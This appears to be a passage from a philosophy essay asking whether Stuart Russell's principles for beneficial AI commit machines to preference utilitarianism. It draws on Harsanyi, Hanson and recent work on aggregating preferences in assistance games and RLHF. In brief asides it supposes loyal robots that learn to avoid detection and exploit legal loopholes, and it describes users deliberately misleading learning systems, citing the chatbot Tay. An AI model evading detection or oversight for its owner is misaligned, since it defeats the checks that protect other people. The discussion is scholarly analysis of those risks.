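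People who don't object to utilitarianism have read the book much as Tasioulas does. One AI safety researcher, who admired the book and had spent two summers at Russell's research center, summarized its plan as aggregate preference utilitarianism for everyone on the planet, perhaps with less weight for motives such as envy. He then set the moral theory aside and worried whether a machine could reliably learn even one person's preferences.

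### Russell's defense of consequentialism

Russell's main argument for consequentialism is that people build machines to bring about consequences, and so should prefer machines that bring about consequences they prefer. On page 217 of *Human Compatible*, he says that without any evidence that machines are self-aware, it makes little sense to build them to be virtuous or to follow moral rules if the consequences are highly undesirable for humanity. Most deontologists could agree, because few of them think that a machine should keep a promise if that would lead to disaster. Russell's argument does little to settle the harder cases, in which keeping the promise makes things only slightly worse, because a person can want a machine that produces good results and also want it to keep its word.

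Russell does find a use for rules. He quotes Mill's remark that sailors go to sea with the nautical almanac already calculated. Similarly, a chess program wins more often with a catalog of standard openings than by reasoning its way to checkmate from the first move. A machine with limited computing power may therefore produce better consequences by following moral rules, or even by adopting a virtuous attitude, than by calculating everything from scratch (p. 218).

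This is Hare's division of labor, with the designer as the archangel and the machine as the child. But Hare wanted children to have firm principles because they lack time, knowledge and self-control. As machines become more capable, they need such principles less, and on Hare's reasoning they should rely more on calculation. This offers little reassurance to anyone who values promises for their own sake, because the machine could eventually stop relying on its rule to keep them.

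Russell also thinks it is incoherent to object that consequentialism would have terrible consequences, since any such result would show only that someone had misapplied the theory. He is right about that objection, but many critics make a different one. For example, a woman may accept that breaking a promise would turn out slightly better and still refuse to break it because she believes that would be wrong.

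Russell would have the machine give her belief some weight, because her unhappiness when someone breaks the rule is a real consequence, though not one "of infinite weight" (p. 218). She would probably feel misunderstood, since her reason for keeping the promise was not that breaking it would upset her. She would think it just as wrong to break a promise that nobody remembered.

Russell's next example is Harriet, who wants to climb Everest. A crude consequentialist robot might carry her up and leave her at the top. Russell answers that a well-designed one would count all her experiences as consequences, such as the challenge and the exultation of succeeding, as well as her presence on the summit. It would check her equipment, stay available in case of an accident, and perhaps accept her right to risk her life (pp. 218–219).

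The conclusion is sensible, but the explanation appeals to experiences, which fits a hedonist better than a preference utilitarian. Suppose the robot could give Harriet a perfect false memory of the climb. Her experiences afterward might be the same, but if she wanted to climb the mountain, she did not get what she wanted. The first principle handles this case better than Russell's defense of it does, because it requires the machine to realize her preferences and does not mention experience.

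### The five commitments

Sen and Williams divide utilitarianism into consequentialism, welfarism and sum-ranking (pp. 3–4). Welfarism is the view that the value of a state of affairs depends only on people's welfare or satisfaction, or on whether they get what they prefer. Sum-ranking means adding up individual utilities. The first principle contains consequentialism and welfarism as a standard for machines, but it does not mention sum-ranking. Comparing the principles with all five commitments of preference utilitarianism gives a more complicated result.

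The principles meet the commitment that only outcomes matter, because the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences. A promise someone made last year affects what the machine does only if people care about promises, now or in the future. Russell allows people's preferences to cover how a result comes about, as Harriet's does, but the machine still gives the process no more weight than people do.

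The principles also match preference utilitarianism in valuing outcomes only by the preferences they satisfy. Russell sees no need for utilitarian philosophers, let alone AI researchers, to specify what people ought to want, since people can do that for themselves (*Human Compatible*, p. 220). He then quotes Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. The only important exception is that he gives animals no direct weight.

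Suppose a farming method saves consumers money, raising their total utility by 10, but lowers the hens' utility by 50. Suppose also that people's concern for the hens lowers human utility by 5. Russell's machine would choose the method because it produces a net human gain of 5. For Singer, the hens' own loss counts too, so the method is clearly wrong. The first principle therefore cannot be preference utilitarianism in Singer's sense. Leaving out animals' own preferences separates Russell less from Harsanyi, whose essay is about the common interests of people in a society.

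The three principles don't require adding preferences together, but Russell does add them in practice. When he asks how a consequentialist machine should evaluate consequences that affect several people, he says that one plausible answer is to give everyone's preferences equal weight, "in other words, to maximize the sum of everyone's utilities" (*Human Compatible*, p. 219). He calls this answer only plausible and never adds it to the principles. Yet nine pages later, he has a robot that serves Alice and Bob maximize the sum, and he calls it utilitarian.

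Russell also provisionally endorses giving everyone's preferences equal weight, but on page 221 he reports a result under which a machine that serves people with different beliefs should gradually shift weight toward those whose beliefs turn out to be accurate. He is also willing to discount malicious preferences. Both adjustments make his position less egalitarian than the textbook theory, although Harsanyi also excluded malicious preferences. A household robot with special loyalty to its owner would depart further from equal weight.

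Russell does not claim that the first principle is the whole criterion of right action, but this does not clearly set him apart from the utilitarians, because Harsanyi did not quite make that claim for his theory either. At the end of his essay in the Sen and Williams collection, Harsanyi writes that the theory covers all interpersonal aspects of morality, but not all of morality (p. 62). His main exception is intellectual honesty, the duty to seek and accept the truth whether or not this increases social utility.

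In *Human Compatible*, Russell says Harsanyi saw his principles as a guide for public decisions and did not expect individuals to be so selfless (p. 220). This understates the theory's scope, because although Harsanyi did not want morality to regulate every hour of a person's life, he applied his theory to private promises as well as public policy. Russell's description therefore makes preference utilitarianism look closer to his own three principles than Harsanyi's essay does. The principles as written share the theory's view of what is valuable. The later pages of Russell's book add most of the theory's method for combining people's preferences, but they do not claim, as the theory does, to cover human conduct.

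### Loyal machines and the Somalia problem

Before he turns to utilitarianism, Russell considers building a machine that serves only its owner, which would not be utilitarian. His first example of what could go wrong is a robot that delays a plane to save its owner's dinner plans. One remedy is to make owners legally liable for what their robots do, as many dog owners are for their dogs. Russell objects on page 216 of *Human Compatible* that liability would only teach a loyal robot to avoid detection.

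Even a robot that committed no crimes would cut in line at the checkout, and if a passerby had a heart attack, it would keep heading home so the ice cream didn't melt. Societies would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes that machines found. Russell thinks people mostly don't exploit such loopholes because they understand the moral principles behind the law or because they aren't clever enough to find them.

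A machine that considers everyone equally has the opposite problem. In Russell's example (p. 226), Harriet comes home from a long day without lunch and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need his help more urgently, and leaves. Russell observes that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one and humanity would get no benefit. He calls this the Somalia problem. He suggests that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him. He also suggests that society might compensate her when it uses Robbie's services, and that robots might coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once.

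The economist Robin Hanson does not think that partial loyalty can work on Russell's own terms. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her. Suppose that cutting in line is worth 10 to Harriet and means a total loss of 12 for the people behind her. With equal weights Robbie waits his turn, but if he counts Harriet's utility one and a half times, her gain becomes 15 and he cuts in. If dinner is worth 10 to Harriet and Robbie could do 1,000 worth of good in Somalia, he will stay home only if her weight is more than 100. A robot with that weight would steal from strangers whenever their loss was less than 100 times her gain.

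Coordination would make this less extreme. If other robots had already met the most urgent needs in Somalia, Robbie might do only 20 units of good there, and a weight a little above 2 would keep him in the kitchen. But he would still cut in line, so Hanson's objection succeeds against loyalty as a simple extra weight.

A commenter under Overcoming Bias' review suggested that a machine could treat departures from the status quo asymmetrically, so that harming a stranger could count for much more than failing to help one. Robbie could then cook for Harriet while people elsewhere went without his help, but he could not delay planes for her. This asymmetry seems to better describe the loyalty people expect from a decent employee. It also relies on a distinction between harming and not helping that is familiar from deontology, whereas a preference utilitarian counts a loss of 10 the same whether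 the robot causes it or fails to prevent it.

Hanson's solution is to keep the machines loyal. He thinks Russell imagines a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the others would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, and smart robot servants would cause no more cheating than smart human servants do. This is plausible if the machines are about equally capable, but less so if the richest owners have much better ones. Loyal machines also don't help people who have no robot, such as those in Somalia. But Hanson's proposal shows that a society could have useful machines that learn and satisfy preferences without having any of them weigh everyone's preferences, because law, custom and bargaining would still settle conflicts.

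Harsanyi's version of preference utilitarianism can allow a robot to be loyal to its owner. Russell says that Robbie must not count everyone equally, as the theory would seem to require, because then there would be no robots and no benefit to humanity. Harsanyi could accept this kind of reason because he was a rule utilitarian, who judged an act by whether it follows the rule that would produce the most utility if everyone who accepted the theory followed it. In the 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he says that breaking a promise will sometimes do slightly more good than keeping it. But if people knew that others would break promises whenever this was so, they could no longer rely on promises, and would stop doing many useful things in return for promised rewards (pp. 58–59). A rule that robots leave home whenever a stranger needs them more would fail for a similar reason, because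 people would stop buying robots.

Rule utilitarianism also suits machines that run the same software. Harsanyi imagines a vote on a measure with 1,000 supporters and 800 opponents. The measure fails if each supporter reasons separately that one vote is very unlikely to be decisive, because most then stay home, but it passes if they all follow a single rule to vote (p. 58). Identical robots that each reasoned separately about where the need was greatest could make the reverse mistake and all go to Somalia. A designer who chooses one rule for millions of robots is in the position that Harsanyi's theory assumes. If that rule includes some loyalty to owners because owners will not otherwise pay, the designer has changed the robots' decision procedure but kept the utilitarian criterion.

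In one respect, Russell's machine is a stricter utilitarian than Harsanyi wanted people to be. Harsanyi agreed with John Rawls that traditional utilitarianism demands too much, since a person who feels like reading a novel must always ask whether it would be better to look after the poor. He therefore gave free choice a value, V. If the best act would produce a social utility of W\*, another act that produces W\*\* is also permissible as long as W\*\* + V ≥ W\* (p. 61). This allows Harriet to spend an evening with a novel. The first principle makes Robbie purely altruistic, so he attaches no value to his own freedom and gets no such allowance.

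### Rules for building a tool

A defender of Russell could accept all of this and reply that a design for a tool is not a theory of right action. Someone who designs a dishwasher to clean plates does not believe that only clean plates have value. Russell addressed the principles to developers, and he thinks people have rights that machines lack. Someone could consistently believe that people must keep their promises even when breaking them would satisfy more preferences, and also want machines to satisfy preferences as much as possible. This reply defeats Tasioulas's charge if it is read literally, as a claim about what Russell thinks is right for everyone.

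The dishwasher comparison is less successful as a defense of the machines. A dishwasher's designer can ignore morality because other people handle it. The owner decides when to run the machine, and the law stops the owner from using it to harm the neighbors. Russell argues against loyal AI on the grounds that this arrangement fails when machines are very capable, because they will find ways around whatever rules people impose from outside. He therefore wants consideration for others to be part of the machine's objective. Since that objective is only to realize preferences, any moral limit on the machine must come from somebody's preferences or from the way it combines them. If Hanson is right that laws and rival machines can restrain a loyal robot, the comparison is much stronger, but Russell loses his main reason for giving the machine everyone's preferences to satisfy.

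The fact that Russell's principles are practical advice does not distinguish them from Harsanyi's theory either. Harsanyi did not think that reason alone could oblige anyone to be moral. He claimed to prove only conditional statements, such as that people who want to act as an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve must act in a certain way (p. 62 of his essay). Russell's advice is also conditional, since it tells anyone who wants machines to benefit humanity to build them to realize human preferences. If being conditional disqualifies Russell's principles as a moral theory, it disqualifies Harsanyi's theory too.

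Sen and Williams argue that utilitarianism, as a theory of public choice, assumes a supreme body that chooses states of affairs for the whole society. They doubt that such a body should exist, since a state can spread its decisions among many agencies (pp. 2–3). Billions of robots that shared one objective and coordinated their actions would be something like that supreme body, even if each belonged to a different household. A person can therefore object to preference utilitarianism in machines without assuming that Russell recommends it as a guide to private life.

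Under the second principle, an uncertain machine lets people stop it because it treats their objections as evidence about what they prefer, which may not be enough to preserve its status as a tool. In the hotel example, deferring to Harriet had an expected value 8 higher than booking at once, entirely because she might dislike the booking. Russell's proof in the notes to *Human Compatible* shows that deferring never has a lower expected value than acting, and that the two are equal only when the robot is certain that the person does not object (p. 316). A robot that knew Harriet's preferences perfectly would gain nothing by asking her. If she tells an uncertain robot that a plan is wrong even though she would enjoy the results, the robot learns that she has another preference, and perhaps how strong it is.

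Whether the machine is only a tool therefore depends a good deal on what people do with its recommendations. Russell expects governments to ask AI systems for solutions to climate change, some of which may reduce the population (p. 225). A minister could treat the machine's plan as a forecast of what would satisfy people most, then ask separately whether it is fair and whether the government has the right to carry it out. The principles would commit that minister to very little moral theory. But a minister who carries out the plan because the machine recommends it is governing by the machine's standard, even if nobody in the government knows Harsanyi's work.

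## Whether the principles require adding up preferences

On the third view, Russell's principles are incomplete because they contain no rule for combining people's utilities. A machine could add the utilities, multiply them or consider only the worst off, and still satisfy the three principles as Russell words them. In the earlier example, where plan A gives Alice a utility of 10 and Bob 1 and plan B gives each of them 5, adding favors plan A, while the other two rules favor plan B.

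The rules also need different information about people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem determines a person's utilities only up to a choice of zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are both correct scales of temperature. If one multiplies all of Bob's utilities by 20, or adds 10 to all of them, the new numbers represent the same preferences and Bob would make the same choices. But the machine may choose a different plan:

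| Bob's utilities | Sum | Product | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | A | B | B |
| Multiplied by 20 | B | B | A |
| Increased by 10 | A | A | A |

Adding people's utilities requires a common unit, multiplying them requires a meaningful zero point for each person, and identifying who is worst off requires both. In the Nash bargaining solution, a version of the product rule from economics, each person's zero point is what they would get if there were no agreement. The rule therefore favors people who would do well without one.

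Anyone who thinks the sum is too harsh on Bob still has to choose a specific replacement. *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2026) shows how easily intuition can go in a circle with three ways to distribute utility between two people: (5, 9), (6, 6) and (6, 7). Many people would prefer (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, and (6, 7) to (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses. They might then prefer (5, 9) to (6, 7), since neither is equal and (5, 9) has the higher total. Any consistent rule has to reject one of these steps. The sum and the product both rank (5, 9) first, while the worst-off rule ranks it last.

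### Harsanyi's theorem

The best argument that the principles require addition after all comes from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 and Russell explains on pages 220 and 221 of *Human Compatible*. It concerns an agent that acts on behalf of a group, and it rests on four assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
2. The agent's preferences satisfy them too.
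3. If everyone in the group is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
4. Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Russell points out that Harsanyi left this assumption unstated.

It follows that the agent ranks options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The constant b makes no difference to the ranking.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose a machine can flip a coin between plans A and B, which gives Alice an expected utility of 7.5 and Bob 3. The third assumption implies that the machine's valuation of any option depends only on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, because both would be indifferent between options that share them. The second implies that the machine must value the coin flip exactly halfway between plan A and plan B. The same kind of averaging must hold for every pair of options and every probability,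 and only a weighted sum of the two utilities plus a constant always satisfies this requirement. Multiplying the utilities, for example, gives 10 for plan A and 25 for plan B, so the coin flip should be worth 17.5, but 7.5 times 3 is 22.5.

One could instead multiply the utilities in each possible outcome and then average the products. This satisfies the second assumption, but it can make the machine reject a gamble that everyone prefers. Suppose plan C reverses plan A and gives Alice 1 and Bob 10. A coin flip between A and C gives each of them an expected utility of 5.5, so both prefer it to plan B, which gives them 5. But plans A and C each have a product of 10, so the machine chooses plan B, which has a product of 25. A machine that averaged the utility of whoever turned out worse off would also choose plan B, even though Alice and Bob both want to take the risk.

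Harsanyi's assumptions seem to fit Russell's machine well. Russell thinks of a rational agent as one that acts as if it maximizes expected utility, and when everyone is indifferent between two options, a machine whose only objective is to realize human preferences has no reason to favor either. If this is right, anyone who accepts the first principle is committed to some weighted sum of people's utilities, at least when people share the same beliefs. Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, list Harsanyi's result first among the issues for a robot that serves many humans.

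But committing to some weighted sum falls well short of preference utilitarianism. The third assumption even allows negative weights, because a machine that always opposed Alice's wishes could still be indifferent whenever everyone, including Alice, was indifferent. Ruling this out requires the stronger Pareto condition, under which the machine must rank one option at least as high as another whenever everyone does. Even then, Bob's weight could be a thousand times Alice's. A machine that prefers plan B to plan A acts as though Bob's utility counted more than 1.25 times as much as Alice's.

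Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a geometric argument which shows that maximizing a weighted sum of people's utilities does little to determine a machine's policy unless the weights are also specified. Each policy the machine could follow is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Since the machine can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape without dents or holes. A policy is Pareto optimal if no alternative would be better for one person without being worse for the other, so the Pareto-optimal policies lie along the shape's upper right edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives a pair of weights for which the policy at that point has the highest weighted sum.

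So if people with shared beliefs used the product rule to pick a Pareto-optimal policy, they would also get a machine that maximizes a weighted sum, with weights determined by the product rule. The moral disagreement between someone who adds preferences and someone who multiplies them is then about how much Alice and Bob should count.

### Objections to the theorem

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the assumption that an agent acting for a group should satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Suppose a machine has one dose of a medicine that Alice and Bob need equally. Giving it to Alice produces utilities of 1 and 0, and giving it to Bob produces 0 and 1. Flipping a coin gives each of them an expected utility of one half. The total is 1 in every case, so a machine that maximizes the sum is indifferent and may give the medicine to Alice without flipping a coin. Diamond thought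 the coin flip was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. But no agent that satisfies the axioms can prefer a coin flip between two options to both options.

One reply is that Bob may care about having a fair chance, in which case losing a coin flip would be better for him than being passed over. Russell's sense of preference is broad enough to include this concern, so the sum could favor the coin flip without violating any axiom. But the coin flip would then be better only if somebody cared about having a fair chance. Anyone who believes that Bob deserves an equal chance whether or not he cares about it will still reject Harsanyi's second assumption. That person could accept Russell's three principles, which leave open whether a machine should distribute chances of satisfaction equally.

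Amartya Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark later developed it. They doubt that the numbers in Harsanyi's sum measure welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent how people choose between gambles, so they reflect attitudes to risk as well as welfare. Suppose Alice and Bob are both cautious, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives them welfare of 81 and 1, and another gives them 36 each. A utilitarian who wants the most welfare would choose the first policy, which has the higher total welfare, 82 to 72. Harsanyi's equally weighted sum favors the second because it has the higher total utility, 12 to 10.

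The philosopher Hilary Greaves defended Harsanyi in a 2017 article. Sen and Weymark assume that welfare is already a definite quantity, which utility may or may not measure correctly. Greaves argues that the ordinary idea of well-being is less precise than that. People can say that one life is better than another, but there may be no definite answer to whether the gap between two lives is twice the gap between two others. If so, utility can give the idea of a quantity of welfare a precise meaning, and no one could coherently ask Harsanyi for a stronger defense of utilitarianism.

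This reply is plausible for welfare, and Russell needs it less than Harsanyi did because Russell's machine is supposed to realize preferences. But the machine still needs a measure of how strongly people prefer things, and willingness to gamble is an imperfect one. If Alice turns down a risky operation that Bob would accept, she may fear the risk more without caring any less about being healthy.

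Real people and machines will meet Harsanyi's assumptions only roughly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that the theorem still holds approximately under small violations of the Pareto condition. Suppose an agent sometimes rates one option above another even though nobody prefers it, but never by more than ε. Then the agent's ratings are always within ε/2 of some weighted sum. If the weights are equal and ε is 1, its ratings for plans A and B are within half a point of 11 and 10, so plan B can at best tie. If ε is 2, plan B could be rated higher. The result still requires the people and the agent to satisfy the axioms of expected utility exactly, so it doesn't answer Diamond's objection.

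People may also be unable to rank some options. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) represents such a person by a set of utility functions, and the person reserves judgment whenever the functions disagree. The paper adds the principle that if nobody in a group considers one option at least as good as another, an agent acting for the group should not either. Then, for every way of picking one utility function from each person, the agent has to take into account some weighted sum of those functions.

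For example, suppose Alice cannot tell whether plan A is worth 10 or 6 to her. With equal weights, plan A has a total of 11 or 7, against 10 for plan B, so an agent that considers both totals must also reserve judgment. The agent still adds up preferences, but the totals don't always show which plan is better.

### Equal weights and a common scale

A weighted sum is preference utilitarianism only if everyone has the same weight. Harsanyi justified equal weights by impartiality, which he also expressed in his thought experiment about having an equal chance of being anyone. But equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are on a common scale. Nascimento notes that the weighted-sum result still holds if any person's utilities are rescaled. For example, multiplying Alice's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 does not change the machine's behavior. Weights that were equal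 before the rescaling are unequal after it, and impartiality does not determine which scale to use.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) propose giving each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adding up people's utilities for each option. They derive this rule from the axioms of expected utility, a strong Pareto condition, and anonymity, which requires that the ranking stay the same if people exchange preferences. The derivation also requires conditions on which options may influence the ranking, and different conditions lead to different versions of the rule.

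A borrowed example about five kindergarten children shows how much the choice of scale matters. Under the first option, four of the children have 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four have 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only these two options, the four children each give the first option 1 and the second 0, and the fifth does the reverse, so the first option wins by 4 to 1. But if the scale also covers options that are merely possible, such as another child dying, then losing one toy is a tiny fraction of the scale while dying is nearly all of it. The second option then wins easily, even though both versions of the scale satisfy anonymity.

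In *Human Compatible* (pages 222 to 224), Russell discusses whether different people's preferences can be measured on a common scale. He quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another without anyone being able to discover it. Kenneth Arrow held that comparisons of different people's utilities have no meaning. To illustrate the difficulty, Russell supposes that Alice might value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, or a pinprick at −1,000 and a lollipop at +1,000. Either way, she would give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick.

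A machine that learns from behavior cannot determine from Alice's trades which pair of numbers is correct, but it has to use one of the pairs to add her utility to Bob's.

Robert Nozick argued that maximizing the sum of utilities would be a bad idea even if one could compare them. He imagined a utility monster, a person whose pleasures and pains are many times as intense as other people's. Any additional resource would produce more utility if it went to the monster than to anyone else, so a machine that maximized total utility would keep giving the monster more. Russell thinks the objection can't be dismissed by replying that no such person exists, because humans are in a sense utility monsters compared with rats and bacteria, whose preferences get little attention in public policy. If utility scales differ between species, they might differ between people too.

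One of several approaches he considers is to assume that everyone has the same scale and say "Tough luck!" to anyone who doesn't. A note on page 318 suggests giving immediate death a utility of 0 and a maximally happy life a utility of 1, much like Peitler and Schlag's scale over all possible options. It seems better to regard this as a decision to treat people equally than as a measurement of how strongly they feel.

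Scientists could also compare brain activity. Russell thinks that if Alice's and Bob's brains and behavior respond to a lollipop in nearly the same way, it would be odd to insist that their enjoyment differs by a factor of a thousand. He is right about enjoyment, but many preferences in his wide sense are about things people will never experience, such as what happens to their grandchildren after their own death. The lack of brain activity after death would not show that the preference was weak.

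Measuring preferences in a common unit such as time does not avoid comparing preferences across people. Lollipops and pinpricks could each be compared with five extra minutes in an airport departure lounge, but those five minutes may matter far more to a parent with a screaming baby than to someone reading a good book.

Russell is less pessimistic than Jevons and Arrow. He suspects that people's scales typically don't differ by very large factors, and that machines can start with broad assumptions and refine them through observation and neuroscience. Such rough comparisons would be enough to put saving Bob's life ahead of sparing Alice a pinprick, but they often wouldn't settle closer cases. In the example of plans A and B, multiplying Bob's utilities by anything more than 1.25 reverses the choice.

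### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's fourth assumption, that everyone has the same beliefs, is obviously false for real people. Critch and Russell show the problem this can cause by imagining a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake, 30 from the whole cake and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green, though neither cares about the color.

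A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's utilities equal weight will cut the cake in half, because half a cake is worth 20 to each of them, for a total of 40, while a whole cake is worth only 30 to whoever gets it. But both would prefer a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet. No fixed pair of weights can give both of them an expected utility of 27.

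Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) prove in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that a Pareto-optimal machine must instead estimate each person's expected utility using that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply each person's initial weight by the probability that person gave to everything the machine has since observed.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.1. If it rains, her weight becomes nine times his. If they make the same predictions for the next day, her weight becomes 81 times his if it rains again, and their weights become equal again if it stays dry. These weights, which determine how much each person's preferences count, change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

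Russell's example on page 221 of *Human Compatible* makes this seem harmless. Alice wants to see a movie and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Robbie pleases them both by promising the movie if it rains and the beach if it doesn't.

The bet on the cake is harder to defend. Whatever the true probability of a red cake, the bet produces total utility of 30 and cutting the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because each thinks the other is badly mistaken. A utilitarian robot with its own estimate of the probabilities would overrule them both and cut the cake. According to Peitler and Schlag, economists have shown more generally that when people's beliefs differ, a group's preferences cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximize expected utility according to a single set of beliefs.

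The case for shifting weights is mostly about getting people to agree. Desai and colleagues consider two nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system together. If each nation expects its own predictions to come true, both will find shared control more attractive when the machine gives more weight to whichever nation predicts more accurately. This is a good reason to put such a rule in a treaty but a poor reason to apply it to everyone on Earth, because people with little education or bad sources of information would gradually lose influence, even over matters on which they had made no mistakes. Russell's principles require neither this rule nor an equally weighted sum of preferences.

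### What uncertainty changes

The aggregation rule might matter less if a machine asks before it acts, as Robbie does in the hotel example. Suppose an act will have a total utility of +15 with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15 = 3. If asking lowers utility by 1 and reveals the act's total utility, the machine can choose to act only if that total is positive, so asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 15 − 1 = 8.

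The machine asks because asking raises the expected sum, so its criterion is still preference utilitarian. A machine designed to help only the worst off could have the same kind of reason to ask, so deference is no evidence of which rule a machine follows.

With several people, it is also unclear whom to ask. Suppose the act always raises Alice's utility by 20, and lowers Bob's by 5 in the good case and 35 in the bad one. The totals are again +15 and −15. Alice will say yes in both cases and Bob will say no in both, so the machine can't learn from either answer which case it is in. It has to find out how much Bob minds, and if he knows it adds up utilities, he has a reason to exaggerate. Under a rule that gave everyone a veto, his refusal would be enough to rule out the act.

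Russell's second principle is about uncertainty over preferences, but a machine could also be uncertain about the rule for aggregating them. On page 226 of *Human Compatible*, Russell considers the suggestion of assigning a probability to each moral theory and maximizing expected moral value. He doubts that probabilities make sense for moral theories in the way they do for tomorrow's weather. Observing people would not settle which aggregation rule to use either, because they would favor different rules and the machine would need a further rule to combine their opinions.

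### Assistance games with many people

The assistance games that Laidlaw and colleagues studied have a single human player, so they don't require an aggregation rule. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, extends the theory to a robot that serves several people with different rewards. The robot's goal is to maximize a social welfare function, another name for an aggregation rule. The paper gives the sum and the worst-off rule as examples, then uses the sum for the rest of its analysis without arguing for it. This is good evidence for the third view, because the mathematics works only after the researchers add an aggregation rule, which the principles do not provide.

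In the original game, the human wants the robot to learn the truth, but when there are several people, each may gain by misleading it. Suppose a robot watches how much time three people spend gardening and then gardens for the average amount. Two of them spend 30 and 20 percent of their time on it, and the third, Bob, would like the robot to spend 40. If he honestly gardens for 40 percent of his own time, the average is 30. If he gardens for 70 percent, the average is 40. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can quickly calculate the best way to mislead a common type of learning algorithm by exaggerating in this way. Their real-world example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that pranksters trained within a day to make racist comments.

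Other ways of combining preferences have this problem too. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies, roughly, that any procedure for making a group choice sometimes rewards dishonesty, unless it lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. The paper's remedy is to learn from behavior that has real consequences for the people involved. Bob is less likely to garden for 70 percent of his time if he has to live with the results. In a simple voting model with three voters and three options, one third of the possible preferences gave someone a reason to lie. Counting the direct consequences of each person's choice as heavily as the collective result reduced that share to one ninth.

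### What preference training adds up

Developers of chatbots already combine the preferences of many people, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score each answer so that the scores predict which one people will choose. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives.

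Borda count can give a very different result from adding up utilities. In the paper's example, a chatbot that advises high school students about college could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 percent of users come from richer families and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 20. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2, but 80 percent of users prefer an answer that leaves it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

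The two rules agree when people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This is because a choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

The same problem arises when the preferences being combined reflect two competing goals set by developers. In the paper's main experiment, human raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on all of them scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of the prompts that tried to trick a chatbot into giving one. The researchers then trained a model that estimated a range of possible scores for each answer, and they judged answers by a score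 near the bottom of that range. This reduced the figure to 13 percent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. Judging an answer by its lowest likely score resembles the worst-off rule.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far such methods can fall short of the utilitarian goal. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. It assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose more consistently when the difference between two answers matters more to them. A number β represents how consistent they are. The second assumption makes the problem easier, because how often people choose an answer gives some information about how strongly they prefer it.

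Even so, when each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, this is about 2.5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose 20 percent of users give one answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 80 percent give that answer 0 and each of the others 0.1. The first answer has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. But when β is 5, the minority chooses the first answer almost every time, while the majority rejects it only about 62 percent of the time. Users therefore choose it in about half of all comparisons, so one cannot tell from the data that it is better.

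Standard training has a worse guarantee than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that if developers don't limit how far the chatbot moves from its original behavior, the distortion is at most the square of the minimum, or about 6.4 for β = 5. But developers normally keep the chatbot close to its original behavior, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. It has the best possible worst-case guarantee by a utilitarian standard, even though it doesn't estimate anyone's utility.

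These results show that ordinary preference training does not reliably implement preference utilitarianism, even if its developers want it to. Gölz and colleagues call average utility a minimal requirement, but the results do not establish that it is the right goal, and someone who gives priority to the worst off could reject it. Putting everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 also assumes the kind of common scale that Jevons and Arrow thought impossible.

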